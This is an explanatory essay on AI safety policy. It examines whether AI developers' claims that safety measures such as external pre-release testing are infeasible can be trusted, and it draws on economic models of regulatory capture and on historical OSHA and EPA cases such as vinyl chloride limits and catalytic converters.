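# Letting industry judge which AI safety proposals are feasible, and the risk of capture

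## What it means for developers to judge feasibility

Researchers, governments and campaigners have proposed many ways to make advanced AI safer, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, tighter security around the models and limits on what companies may release. Before a proposal becomes law or company policy, somebody has to decide whether it would work in practice, and officials often ask the companies that build the models. A *feasibility screen* is any step before the final decision at which proposals are dropped as impractical.

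AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know more than anyone else about what a safety measure would cost them and how hard it would be to carry out. The strictest measures would also cost them money, delay their work or restrict what they can do. So when developers judge which proposals are feasible, or officials rely on the developers' word, they may reject feasible proposals as well as infeasible ones, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which are which.

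### One measure, five meanings of "feasible"

One example is whether it is feasible for an outside organisation to test a new model before its release. The developer gives the organisation temporary access to the model, and the organisation looks for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack.

A measure is *technically feasible* if anyone can carry it out with existing or foreseeable means. Outside audits before release seem to meet that standard easily. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. It found that 98% of them considered such audits technically feasible. That figure needs some caution, because only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry and because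 the survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, both of which a developer might well doubt.

Whether a developer judges a test feasible also depends on how thorough the test is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sorts audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. The levels differ in *stringency*, meaning how much a measure demands of a developer and therefore how far it can constrain what the developer does.

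A measure is *economically feasible* if firms can bear its cost and stay in business. Outside testing does well by this standard, at least for the largest developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the more ambitious arrangements so far, in which six people from Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, work inside OpenAI for four months. At half a million dollars per person-year, which is a generous guess, those two person-years of labour would cost a million dollars, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The developer's staff time may be scarcer than money. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the employees who know how to set up the safeguards for outside access may not have time to do it. They think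 standard terms and a dedicated liaison would ease most of this problem.

A four-week test is technically possible, but it may conflict with a developer's release schedule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, got one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

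A month's delay also hurts a developer more if a competitor launches in the meantime, so a developer may find a measure impossible to adopt alone but tolerable if its competitors adopt it too. Events in September 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same in response (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that leaders of several companies backed such evaluators that month, as a first step towards pacing AI development. It is hard to know how far the companies moved together because they reassured one another, and how far because of public alarm over recent incidents.

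Finally, "feasible" can mean politically passable. In the United States, the audit arrangement that passed in 2026 was voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stricter rules may be passable in other jurisdictions. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

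A developer who calls outside testing infeasible could mean several things, and its judgment deserves more deference on some than on others. Its engineers are well placed to judge whether the testing is technically possible. The developer also knows what the testing would cost, though an independent accountant could check its figures. The developer chooses its own launch date, so an objection that testing doesn't fit the schedule is mostly a preference. If the objection is that testing would put the developer behind its rivals, a rule that bound every developer would remove the problem. That objection therefore supports making testing compulsory, but in a meeting officials can easily mistake it for an argument against testing. Developers have no special insight into what is politically passable, except into their own opposition, which is one of the obstacles. Regulators and courts in other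 industries have had to separate some of these meanings, especially technical feasibility from economic feasibility.

A developer can also accept outside testing and then decide how much of it is practical. Several safety researchers thought the pilot that OpenAI announced in November 2026 fell well short of Altman's promise. One of them told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, may ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may also publish what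 it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public can learn about stricter tests that OpenAI turns down.

### Where a developer can remove a proposal

The power of a developer's judgement depends on the procedure. Under *self-regulation*, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* places the White House agreement in this category, even though the government hosted the talks. A self-regulating developer can drop a measure by leaving it out of its rules, or by amending them later, without any outsider's agreement.

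Under *co-regulation*, industry helps write the rules, and a public authority must approve them or can replace them. Developers can influence the rules during drafting, before the text reaches the authority. Their bargaining power depends on the *backstop*, the rule that applies if the authority refuses industry's proposal. A developer that strongly wants to avoid the backstop will concede more.

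*Standard setting* leaves it to committees of technical experts, many of them company employees, to specify what a firm must do to comply. These committees usually seek consensus, so a member can get a requirement removed from a draft by objecting to it for long enough. This matters more when the law relies on the standard. For example, firms that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the relevant law.

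In a *stakeholder review*, the authority drafts the rule itself and invites companies, researchers and the public to comment. A developer cannot remove anything from the rule, so it has to persuade the official who writes it, in a written comment or in a private meeting before any draft exists.

### Why ask developers at all

Officials have sound reasons to ask developers what is feasible. Developers hold the models, and some of the relevant facts are visible only from inside the company. Suppose a legislator wants outside testers to see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word. This would make the testers' estimates of the model's abilities more accurate. But as Charnock and colleagues explain, a tester could also use those probabilities to work out hidden details of the model's size and architecture, which the company has good reason to protect. A legislator could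 easily miss this risk, but an engineer at the company would spot it at once and could propose a remedy, such as letting testers work on site or through a controlled interface.

An outsider can also easily write a rule that nobody could sensibly follow. For example, a law might require 20 business days of outside testing on the exact version that the developer will release. If the testers find a flaw on day 15 and the developer repairs it, the model has changed and the 20 days start again, so the developer is penalized for acting on the test. Charnock and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the testers end up examining something other than the released product. Another law might require every developer to prove facts about its training data cryptographically, without revealing the data. Researchers have built tools for this,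 but the tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. Screening out rules like these helps everybody, including people who want strict regulation, because an unworkable rule tends to discredit the idea behind it.

This argument supports asking developers what is feasible, but it does not show that their answer should be final or that nobody else could give one. Brundage and colleagues, a large group of researchers, auditors and academics, judged that the two highest levels of audit are not yet feasible. None of them listed a frontier AI developer as an affiliation. Their judgment is more believable because many of them would like those audits to happen, and some might be hired to do them. They kept the two levels in the proposal and recommended research and pilot audits to make them possible.

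### Capture, and how to recognise it

Economists and political scientists have long feared that industry will bend regulation to its own ends. George Stigler, the economist who formalised this idea, thought that industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The same article names conditions that make an industry prone to this, all of which AI meets: fast technical change, regulators who know much less than the firms, and resources concentrated in few hands.

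In Stigler's model, established firms welcomed heavy regulation because it kept newcomers out. Later scholars widened the idea to cover rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on that later work to define *regulatory capture* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through some identifiable channel. If a legislature drops outside testing because it cannot find the money for inspectors, the public may lose, but this isn't capture because industry did not bring it about. It also isn't capture if a developer talks the legislature out of the self-defeating 20-day rule above, because the public is better off.

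Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. They showed each interviewee a list of channels and asked which were most relevant in American AI policy at the time. The table shows the counts they give in their text.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, goals and measurements policymakers consider | 15 |
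| Advocacy | Deal with policymakers directly, for example in meetings and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Share facts selectively, withhold them or mislead | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' regard for technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
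| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to officials and campaigns | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall the process on purpose | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with more material than they can assess | 1 |

Interviewees also talked about personal networks, people moving between jobs in government and industry, and influence over private auditors and standards bodies.

Control over what policymakers know and discuss ranks high in this list, well above money. That matters for feasibility because a claim that something cannot be done is information that the listener usually cannot check. A former congressional staffer told the interviewers that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than their opponents. The staffer also remembered a cryptocurrency hearing where a company's witnesses mixed real expertise with points that suited the company.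 Feasibility claims are likely to be mixed in the same way. A policy executive at a think tank thought the stage before anyone drafts a law might be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like.

The counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, but they don't measure how often it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Yet most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured in early 2024.

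Carpenter (2014) observes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that scholars have had great difficulty showing that capture exists, let alone how much of it there is, and that generations of research have offered associations and correlations as evidence. Correlations are not enough to prove capture, and industry's approval of a rule is not by itself evidence of it, because the rule may be a good one, or one that officials would have written anyway. One could reverse the burden of proof and presume capture whenever an agency keeps adopting what the regulated firms propose. That would be cautious, but it would also treat officials as captured when the developers they listened to were right.

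To prove that a feasibility screen has been captured, a critic has to show that a strict measure dropped out, that developers' claims helped to push it out, and that it would have worked at a tolerable cost. The last part is hard to prove because a measure that nobody adopts rarely gets a trial. Strict measures are also harder on average, so even an unbiased screen would remove more of them than mild ones. If ten strict proposals go in and four are hopeless, a screen that removes only those four has worked correctly, but one that removes three more has rejected workable measures. The critic therefore needs evidence that strict measures drop out more often than their real difficulty warrants.

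## How a feasibility screen can remove strong measures

A feasibility screen can reject strict, worthwhile measures even if every developer answers honestly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, similarly says that capture need not involve corruption. Economists worked out most of the ways this can happen decades ago, using simple models of school budgets, expert advice and company accounts.

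### Counting only the developer's share of the benefit

Suppose that a safety measure brings society a benefit *b* and costs the developer *c*. Some of the benefit goes to the developer itself, since fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits and fewer lost customers. Call the developer's share *s*, a fraction between 0 and 1. Society gains from the measure whenever *b* is larger than *c*, but the developer gains only if

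*c* ≤ *s* × *b*.

A manager who has to say which measures are practical will tend to name only those that meet this condition. The screen then removes every measure that costs between *s* × *b* and *b*, although each would make society better off. This test is also stricter than economic feasibility, because the developer could often pay *c* and stay in business but would get too little back to make the expense worthwhile.

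The following example uses invented numbers. The developer gets a fifth of the benefit (*s* = 0.2), and costs and benefits are in the same units. "Security" here means protecting a model from theft by a foreign state, and a "conditional pause" is a commitment to stop development if tests find a specified danger.

| Measure | Benefit *b* | Cost *c* | Net benefit *b* − *c* | Most the developer would pay (0.2 × *b*) | Passes? |
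|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Published framework | 15 | 2 | 13 | 3 | Yes |
| Outside testing | 40 | 12 | 28 | 8 | No |
| Security against state attackers | 90 | 45 | 45 | 18 | No |
| Conditional pause | 120 | 100 | 20 | 24 | No |

All five measures are worth having, and together they would bring a net benefit of 115. Only incident reporting and the published framework pass the screen, with a combined net benefit of 22. The screen therefore removes about four fifths of the net benefit. The largest loss is the security measure, which would have cost half as much as its benefit.

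The same screen is useful when some of the proposals are bad. Suppose several other proposed measures each have a benefit of 30 and a cost of 60. The developer rejects them all, because a fifth of 30 is only 6. An authority that ignored the developer and adopted everything would lose 30 on each. With three bad proposals, it would still do slightly better than the screen, with 115 − 90 = 25 against 22. With four, it would end up at minus 5, well below the screen. The case for a screen therefore depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on the developer's incentives, and if most proposals are careless, even a badly biased screen may be worth having. An independent assessor who compared *b* with *c* would keep the full 115 however many bad proposals came in, but would need to know *c*, which the developer knows best.

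In this model the screen can reject good measures but never passes harmful ones, because *s* is below 1 and any measure that passes must therefore cost less than its benefit to society. Harmful measures could pass if they also benefited the developer at other people's expense, for example by requiring a licence that small rivals could not afford. Stigler worried about such rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* counters that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, although large ones have used existing regulation to their advantage.

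The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that stricter measures cost more per unit of benefit. The ratio of cost to benefit rises from 0.1 for incident reporting to 0.83 for the pause, and the screen's cutoff is 0.2. All five measures would pass if each cost 15% of its benefit, and all five would fail if each cost 25%. The assumption is plausible, because people usually do the cheap things first and because the strictest measures can reduce a developer's revenue as well as take up staff time. It won't hold everywhere, though. Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI, for example, looks cheap for a fairly demanding measure.

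The developer's share of the harm may also shrink as the danger grows, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the harm. A screen would then be biased against measures that prevent the worst disasters, even if they cost no more per unit of benefit than other measures. Stricter liability could raise the share up to that limit. At *s* = 0.3, the developer in the earlier example would accept outside testing, and at 0.5 it would accept the security measure too. It would also accept outside testing if a government subsidy covered 4 of the 12 that the testing costs.

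Some of a developer's costs may not be costs to society. If customers leave for a rival while the developer is still testing, the rival gains most of what the developer loses. The developer will honestly count the lost business as a cost of testing, but an official who copies its figure into a cost-benefit analysis will overstate the measure's cost to society.

### The power to make the only offer

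In the example above, the developer could only accept or reject a measure. Under co-regulation, the developer also helps write the text, and the authority must then accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much power this gives to whoever writes the proposal.

Romer and Rosenthal studied local referendums on public spending in the United States. For example, a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget proposes a single figure to the voters. If they reject it, the district gets a fall-back already set by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Voters can choose only between the proposal and the fall-back, not the figure they would like best, so the superintendent asks for the largest sum that a majority still prefers to the fall-back. The worse the fall-back is, the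 more the superintendent can get. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If the new bridge is worth building at all, the amount spent on it should not depend on the state of the old one. Yet the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved.

The superintendent wants more money and AI developers want less regulation, but the same logic applies. Suppose rules are scored by strictness. The regulator wants an 8, the developer wants a 3, and the existing rules are at 2. Each side prefers the rule closest to its ideal. The developer proposes 3, and the disappointed regulator accepts because 3 is closer to 8 than 2 is. The developer gets exactly the rule it wanted without anyone saying anything false.

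Now give the regulator a backstop at 6. It will refuse anything milder, and the developer has to offer 6. Neither side has changed its mind about what it wants, and no new evidence about feasibility has come in, but the rule is twice as strict. Other backstops give other results:

| Rule that applies if the regulator refuses | Proposals the regulator would accept | What the developer offers |
|---|---|---|
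| 2 (the existing rules) | 2 to 14 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 only | 8 |
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 |
| 13 | 3 to 13 | 3 |

A backstop loses its force if it is much stricter than what the regulator wants. If the backstop is at 13, the regulator dislikes it as much as a rule at 3, and a developer who knows this can offer 3 and get it. So a threat to ban a technology may extract less than a threat to impose a tough but tolerable standard. Romer and Rosenthal saw the same problem in a plan, then before Congress, to review American federal programmes regularly, starting each review from a budget of zero. They thought the plan might strengthen the agencies, because legislators would approve almost any budget for a programme they could not bear to lose.

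The model has clear limits, most of which its authors state. It has only one vote, and the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. A developer who had to guess would probably offer a bit more than the minimum, to be safe. A regulator that can amend the proposal or write its own, and has the staff and knowledge to do so, is in a much stronger position than the model's voters.

The regulator also accepts 3 on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a weak rule is better than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum level of investment in safety for either the developer of a general-purpose model or the specialist who adapts it. In this model, a weak minimum can backfire.

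Self-regulation leads to a similar result. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, which police their own members for fraud. If such a body cares only about its members' welfare, it investigates less often than customers would like. The threat of government enforcement makes it investigate more, but only "just enough to pre-empt" the government, much as the developer offers 6 and no more. These predictions held up in the laboratory experiment described in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016). In theory, government oversight can undo much of the industry's advantage even if the government would be worse at the job than the industry body. So even a fairly clumsy backstop can be useful, as long as the industry believes the regulator would use it.

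### Advice that officials cannot check

A regulator that writes its own rules still needs to know how hard a measure would be to carry out. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a listener can learn from an expert who knows more and wants something slightly different. In their model, the expert faces no direct penalty for what they say, and the listener cannot verify it. Economists call this *cheap talk*.

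Suppose the difficulty of a measure is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The regulator wants to relax the rule by the same number of points, so by 40 if the difficulty is 40. The developer always wants 10 points more. If the regulator believed precise answers, a developer with a difficulty of 40 would say 50. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the developer would then say 60, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from precise numbers.

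Vague statements can still be credible. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a formula for how many, which is two with these numbers. The developer can credibly say "this is fairly easy" for any difficulty up to 30 and "this is hard" for anything above. The regulator then relaxes the rule by the average difficulty in that range, which is 15 for "fairly easy" and 65 for "hard". A developer whose difficulty is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to exaggerate, and developers on either side of that boundary prefer the statement that is true for them. Three different statements would be credible if the developer wanted only 5 extra points, and none would be if it wanted 25 or more.

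So the developer can give the same answer for a measure with a difficulty of 35 as for one with a difficulty of 95 without lying about either, and the regulator treats them the same. This does not by itself bias the regulator against strict rules, because it relaxes the rule at 35 far too much and the rule at 95 too little, and is right on average. Cheap talk removes strict measures in particular only if another factor is present, such as officials taking "hard" more literally than they should.

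The conflict is often stronger with the strictest measures, because the developer wants the measure gone whether it is easy or hard, so its answer provides no information. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to a firm that asks job applicants whether they are good employees, when every applicant will say yes. A regulator that doesn't understand this will drop the measure instead of ignoring the answer and relying on what it believed before it asked.

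Officials can still learn something by asking a developer which of two measures would work better, since a developer who dislikes both equally has little reason to mislead them. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products, who can credibly say which is better even though nobody would believe a claim that both are excellent. He also warns that this honesty may be fragile, since any slight preference of the seller's could spoil it. Asking several experts can also help. If the regulator can respond to contradictory answers with a rule that all of them would hate, honesty may become their safest choice. This is much less promising if the experts work for companies that agree on their answers beforehand through a trade association.

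### Evidence that stays inside the company

Developers can back up their claims with invoices, staffing plans and test results. Some models assume that a firm can withhold such evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981. They reached the optimistic conclusion that firms can be expected to disclose the evidence without being forced to.

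Suppose a measure would cost $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50 million, all equally likely, and the developer can prove the true figure. It wants the regulator to think the cost is high. If the regulator inferred nothing from silence, it would guess the average, $30 million, so a developer with a cost of $40 or $50 million would prove it. The regulator would then know that a silent developer has a cost of $30 million or less, and would guess $20 million. Now a developer with a cost of $30 million would want to prove it too. This continues until only a developer with a cost of $10 million has nothing to gain by speaking, and the regulator can infer that cost from its silence. On this reasoning, officials should assume that a developer who offers no figures has low costs.

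In practice firms keep plenty of information to themselves. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers stay silent even when disclosure would not hurt the firm's earnings. One is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has the information. Take the same example, but suppose there is an even chance that the developer has never worked out what the measure would cost. A developer with a cost of 30 or more still discloses its estimate, but one with a cost of 10 or 20 keeps quiet and passes for a developer that has no estimate. To the regulator, a silent developer has a five in seven chance of having no estimate (average cost 30) and a two in seven chance of hiding a low one (average cost 15), so it puts the cost at about 26. If the measure is worth 25, the regulator drops it, even when the developer knows that the cost is only 10.

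If a feasibility screen rejects measures whose cost is unknown, that matters a lot for AI, because many of the strict proposals are new and it is believable that nobody has costed them. Such a screen also gives a developer a reason not to study the costs closely. A high estimate would help its case, but the developer can't be sure in advance that the estimate will be high, and employees or a court might later reveal a low one.

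A developer may also have a more legitimate reason to withhold its cost estimates. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, examined information whose release would itself harm the firm, such as trade secrets. A full account of what a safety test costs might show rivals how much computing power a developer has and how it uses it. But a developer hiding an embarrassingly low estimate can give the same reason.

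A developer can also choose which evidence to show. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a salesman with a chart on which one furnace has the lowest lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show. Similarly, a developer could give officials a cost estimate for only the most expensive version of a measure, or submit more comments than they have time to read so that they miss an unfavorable figure.

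Most of this research is about managers and investors, where the incentives are reversed. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), a manager discloses only news that is favourable enough. A company that opposes a new rule has reason to tell investors that the rule will be cheap and the regulator that it will be ruinous. A listed developer has to talk to both, so officials can compare what it tells them with what it tells its shareholders.

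### Measures that nobody proposes

Supporters of a strong measure may never propose it, because they think it pointless to ask or worry that an extreme request will damage the credibility they need for a modest one. A developer then does not have to reject the measure.

That calculation can be reasonable and still give the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaigner values the security measure from the first example at its net benefit to society, 45, and believes that a refusal would do 6 units of damage to her reputation. If she thinks officials would agree one time in ten, the expected gain is 4.5 and the expected damage is 5.4, so she keeps quiet. If the true chance is one in four, she should have asked, since the expected gain would be 11.25 and the expected damage 4.5. But she won't find out, because nobody tests her estimate. Anyone who later studies the record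 will find no strict proposal and no refusal. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to study this kind of influence, which leaves no open dispute.

Some people in AI policy say that advocates commonly hold back proposals they consider infeasible. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe, who want the development of human-level AI to stop, write that too many of the safety researchers, investors and politicians they spoke to said a halt would be great but was infeasible. These people therefore advocated something milder and were careful not to sound extreme. Leahy and Gabe call this lying. They also complain that AI companies could then cite the milder proposals, such as the companies' own safety policies, to make a halt look like a fringe idea. If that is right, each person who stays quiet about wanting a halt makes it harder for others to call for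 one.

One commenter on the post replied that someone can want a $20 minimum wage and honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. Another asked whether most people at the organisations in question wanted a halt. The second point is a serious problem for any claim about self-censorship, since someone who doesn't propose a strict measure may simply not believe in it.

There is some evidence that proposers misjudge what politicians will accept. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that experts advised his campaign group, ControlAI, to stick to current issues with politicians. The group raised extinction and superintelligence anyway. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign, which includes a call for binding regulation. This suggests that the experts were too pessimistic, at least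 about whether lawmakers would listen. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than average, and supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a costly law.

The evidence from a single bill is harder to interpret. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) was published by MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI an extinction threat. Its author had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to speak openly about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The drafters were more cautious, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had still been slightly too controversial, and that a milder one might have passed. *A case for courage* concludes that the bill was too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of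 an ordinary industry, but it admits that the veto fits both explanations. Its author later found that many of the people he approached responded well to blunt warnings, including five of seven national security professionals, who strongly praised his book. The drafter replied that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

### What to look for in real cases

The record of other industries, and of AI so far, is most useful where the filtering hypothesis leads to different predictions than the view that strict measures are simply hard.

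| Where to look | If the screen filters out workable measures | If the measures were really infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| A law imposes a measure that firms called infeasible | Firms comply, at a cost well below their forecast | Firms miss the deadline, shut down, or get exemptions that independent engineers support |
| People with no stake assess the same measures | They find many of the rejected measures workable | They reject much the same measures as the firms |
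| The backstop becomes tougher | Industry offers more, up to about the level of the backstop | Industry's offer stays where it was |
| Two measures are equally difficult | Firms accept the one that helps their business and reject the one that mainly protects others | Firms treat both alike |
| Firms publish cost estimates | They document high costs and go quiet about low ones | They volunteer low estimates as well |
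| Proposers speak in private | They favour stricter measures than they propose | They want roughly what they propose |

Forced compliance is the most direct of these tests, but it will probably make industry look less reliable than it is. Legislators tend to impose a measure over industry's objections when they have reason to think it will work. Hopeless proposals rarely become law, so there is less evidence of the cases in which industry was right.

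If industry changes its offer when the backstop gets tougher, that is good evidence that the earlier limit was not technical. It does not show that the stricter rule was worth its cost, because firms may also accept a bad rule if the alternative is worse. Comparing places also helps if their backstops differ for reasons unrelated to how hard the measure is. Romer and Rosenthal found a similar case in Oregon, where the budget that a school district could set without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916. They predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would later have larger budgets, other things being equal, because their voters faced a worse fallback.

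The filtering hypothesis would be much less plausible if developers rejected strict measures as often as equally difficult mild ones, or if they regularly withdrew their objections once somebody had built the missing tools. It would also be less plausible if developers often told regulators that a measure cost less than expected, since they have little to gain from saying so.

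## How often industry has been right that a safety measure was infeasible

For half a century, American regulators have imposed limits on pollution and workplace hazards that companies said were impossible to meet. The outcomes of many of these cases are documented. Industry was usually wrong, though less often than campaigners tend to suppose, and some of its well-known objections were right.

### What "feasible" means in American law

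The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Congress added the phrase after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original wording could close every business in the country. Textile companies later argued that the phrase required OSHA to weigh the benefits of an exposure limit against its costs. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that OSHA need not compare costs with benefits because Congress had already done so when it wrote the Act.

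It is hard to prove that an industry will be able to do something it has never done. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with that problem in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980). OSHA had proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air and then adopted 50. The court required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could develop and install controls that would meet the limit in most of its operations, but OSHA did not have to find a firm that had already done so. The court also allowed a rule whose costs would drive some weak firms out of business, provided that the industry as a whole would survive. It upheld most of the lead standard but told OSHA to produce better evidence for several industries.

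A company cannot defeat a rule under these tests by showing that it would lose money by complying. Other American laws are worded differently. Vehicle safety standards, for example, must be "practicable", which gave truck makers a way to contest a rule, as described below.

The lead limit was a *technology-forcing* rule, meaning one that regulators set before the means to meet it exist because they expect companies to develop them. Most limits are more cautious. The EU's industrial emission limits, for instance, are based on what good existing plants achieve. Because a technology-forcing rule depends on future engineering, its outcome tests the industry's forecast as well as the regulator's.

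### Vinyl chloride

Chemical companies make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. By January 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975), 13 workers exposed to it had died of a rare liver cancer, and studies had found cancer in rats at concentrations as low as 50 parts per million (ppm). In October 1974 OSHA cut the legal limit on workers' average exposure over an eight-hour shift from 500 ppm to 1 ppm.

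The companies said this was impossible. According to an industry-commissioned study, a shutdown of PVC production could eliminate as many as 2.2 million jobs. OSHA's own technical consultant also thought the limit infeasible, and put the total cost at about $1 billion, including the replacement of lost production capacity. In court the companies argued that the record contained no evidence plants could reach 1 ppm, and that employees would have to wear respirators full time.

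The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the limit in January 1975, but its ruling is weak evidence about feasibility. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a comment published at the time in the Environmental Law Reporter, observed that the judges strongly emphasized the danger to the 6,500 workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could comply.

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the industry complied fully with OSHA's vinyl chloride limit within 18 months, although OSHA had allowed for seven years. Companies sealed leaks, improved ventilation, changed their reactors and automated tasks that had exposed workers to the gas. Within a year, they also had a new process for stripping leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic.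 B.F. Goodrich, which had sued to overturn the limit, developed such a process and licensed it to competitors. The industry spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. Costs rose and capacity fell, but only modestly.

The companies in this story may well have believed what they said, though campaigners often cite it as proof that industry lies about feasibility. The billion-dollar estimate came from OSHA's consultant, so it is not evidence of how far the companies exaggerated. The Office of Technology Assessment also accepts that in 1974 nobody had field evidence of how a plant could get down to 1 ppm. Both the companies and the consultant, who had no plant to protect, underestimated what the companies' engineers would achieve once the limit was law.

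### Catalytic converters

The car standards are a less clear-cut case. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. No car in production came close. The Act allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the deadline for one year if the technology was not available and the manufacturers had tried in good faith.

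The American carmakers' good faith was in question. The Justice Department had sued them in 1969 for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they had settled without admitting that they had. If the charge was right, the industry was partly responsible for the lack of pollution-control technology in 1970.

Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester applied for the suspension, and sued when the EPA refused. In 1973 Judge Harold Leventhal's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *International Harvester Company v. Ruckelshaus* sent the decision back to the agency. The EPA had based its prediction of success on adjusted results from the companies' tests, but the National Academy of Sciences had reported in 1972 that the technology was not yet available. The court also compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. Wrongly refusing a delay might force a large carmaker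 to halt production and lay off workers, while wrongly granting one would make the air somewhat dirtier, with the effect limited because most cars on the road would be older models. According to LexPlug's case summary, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, an agency that refuses a delay when that is the riskier mistake must give a reasoned defence of its method of prediction.

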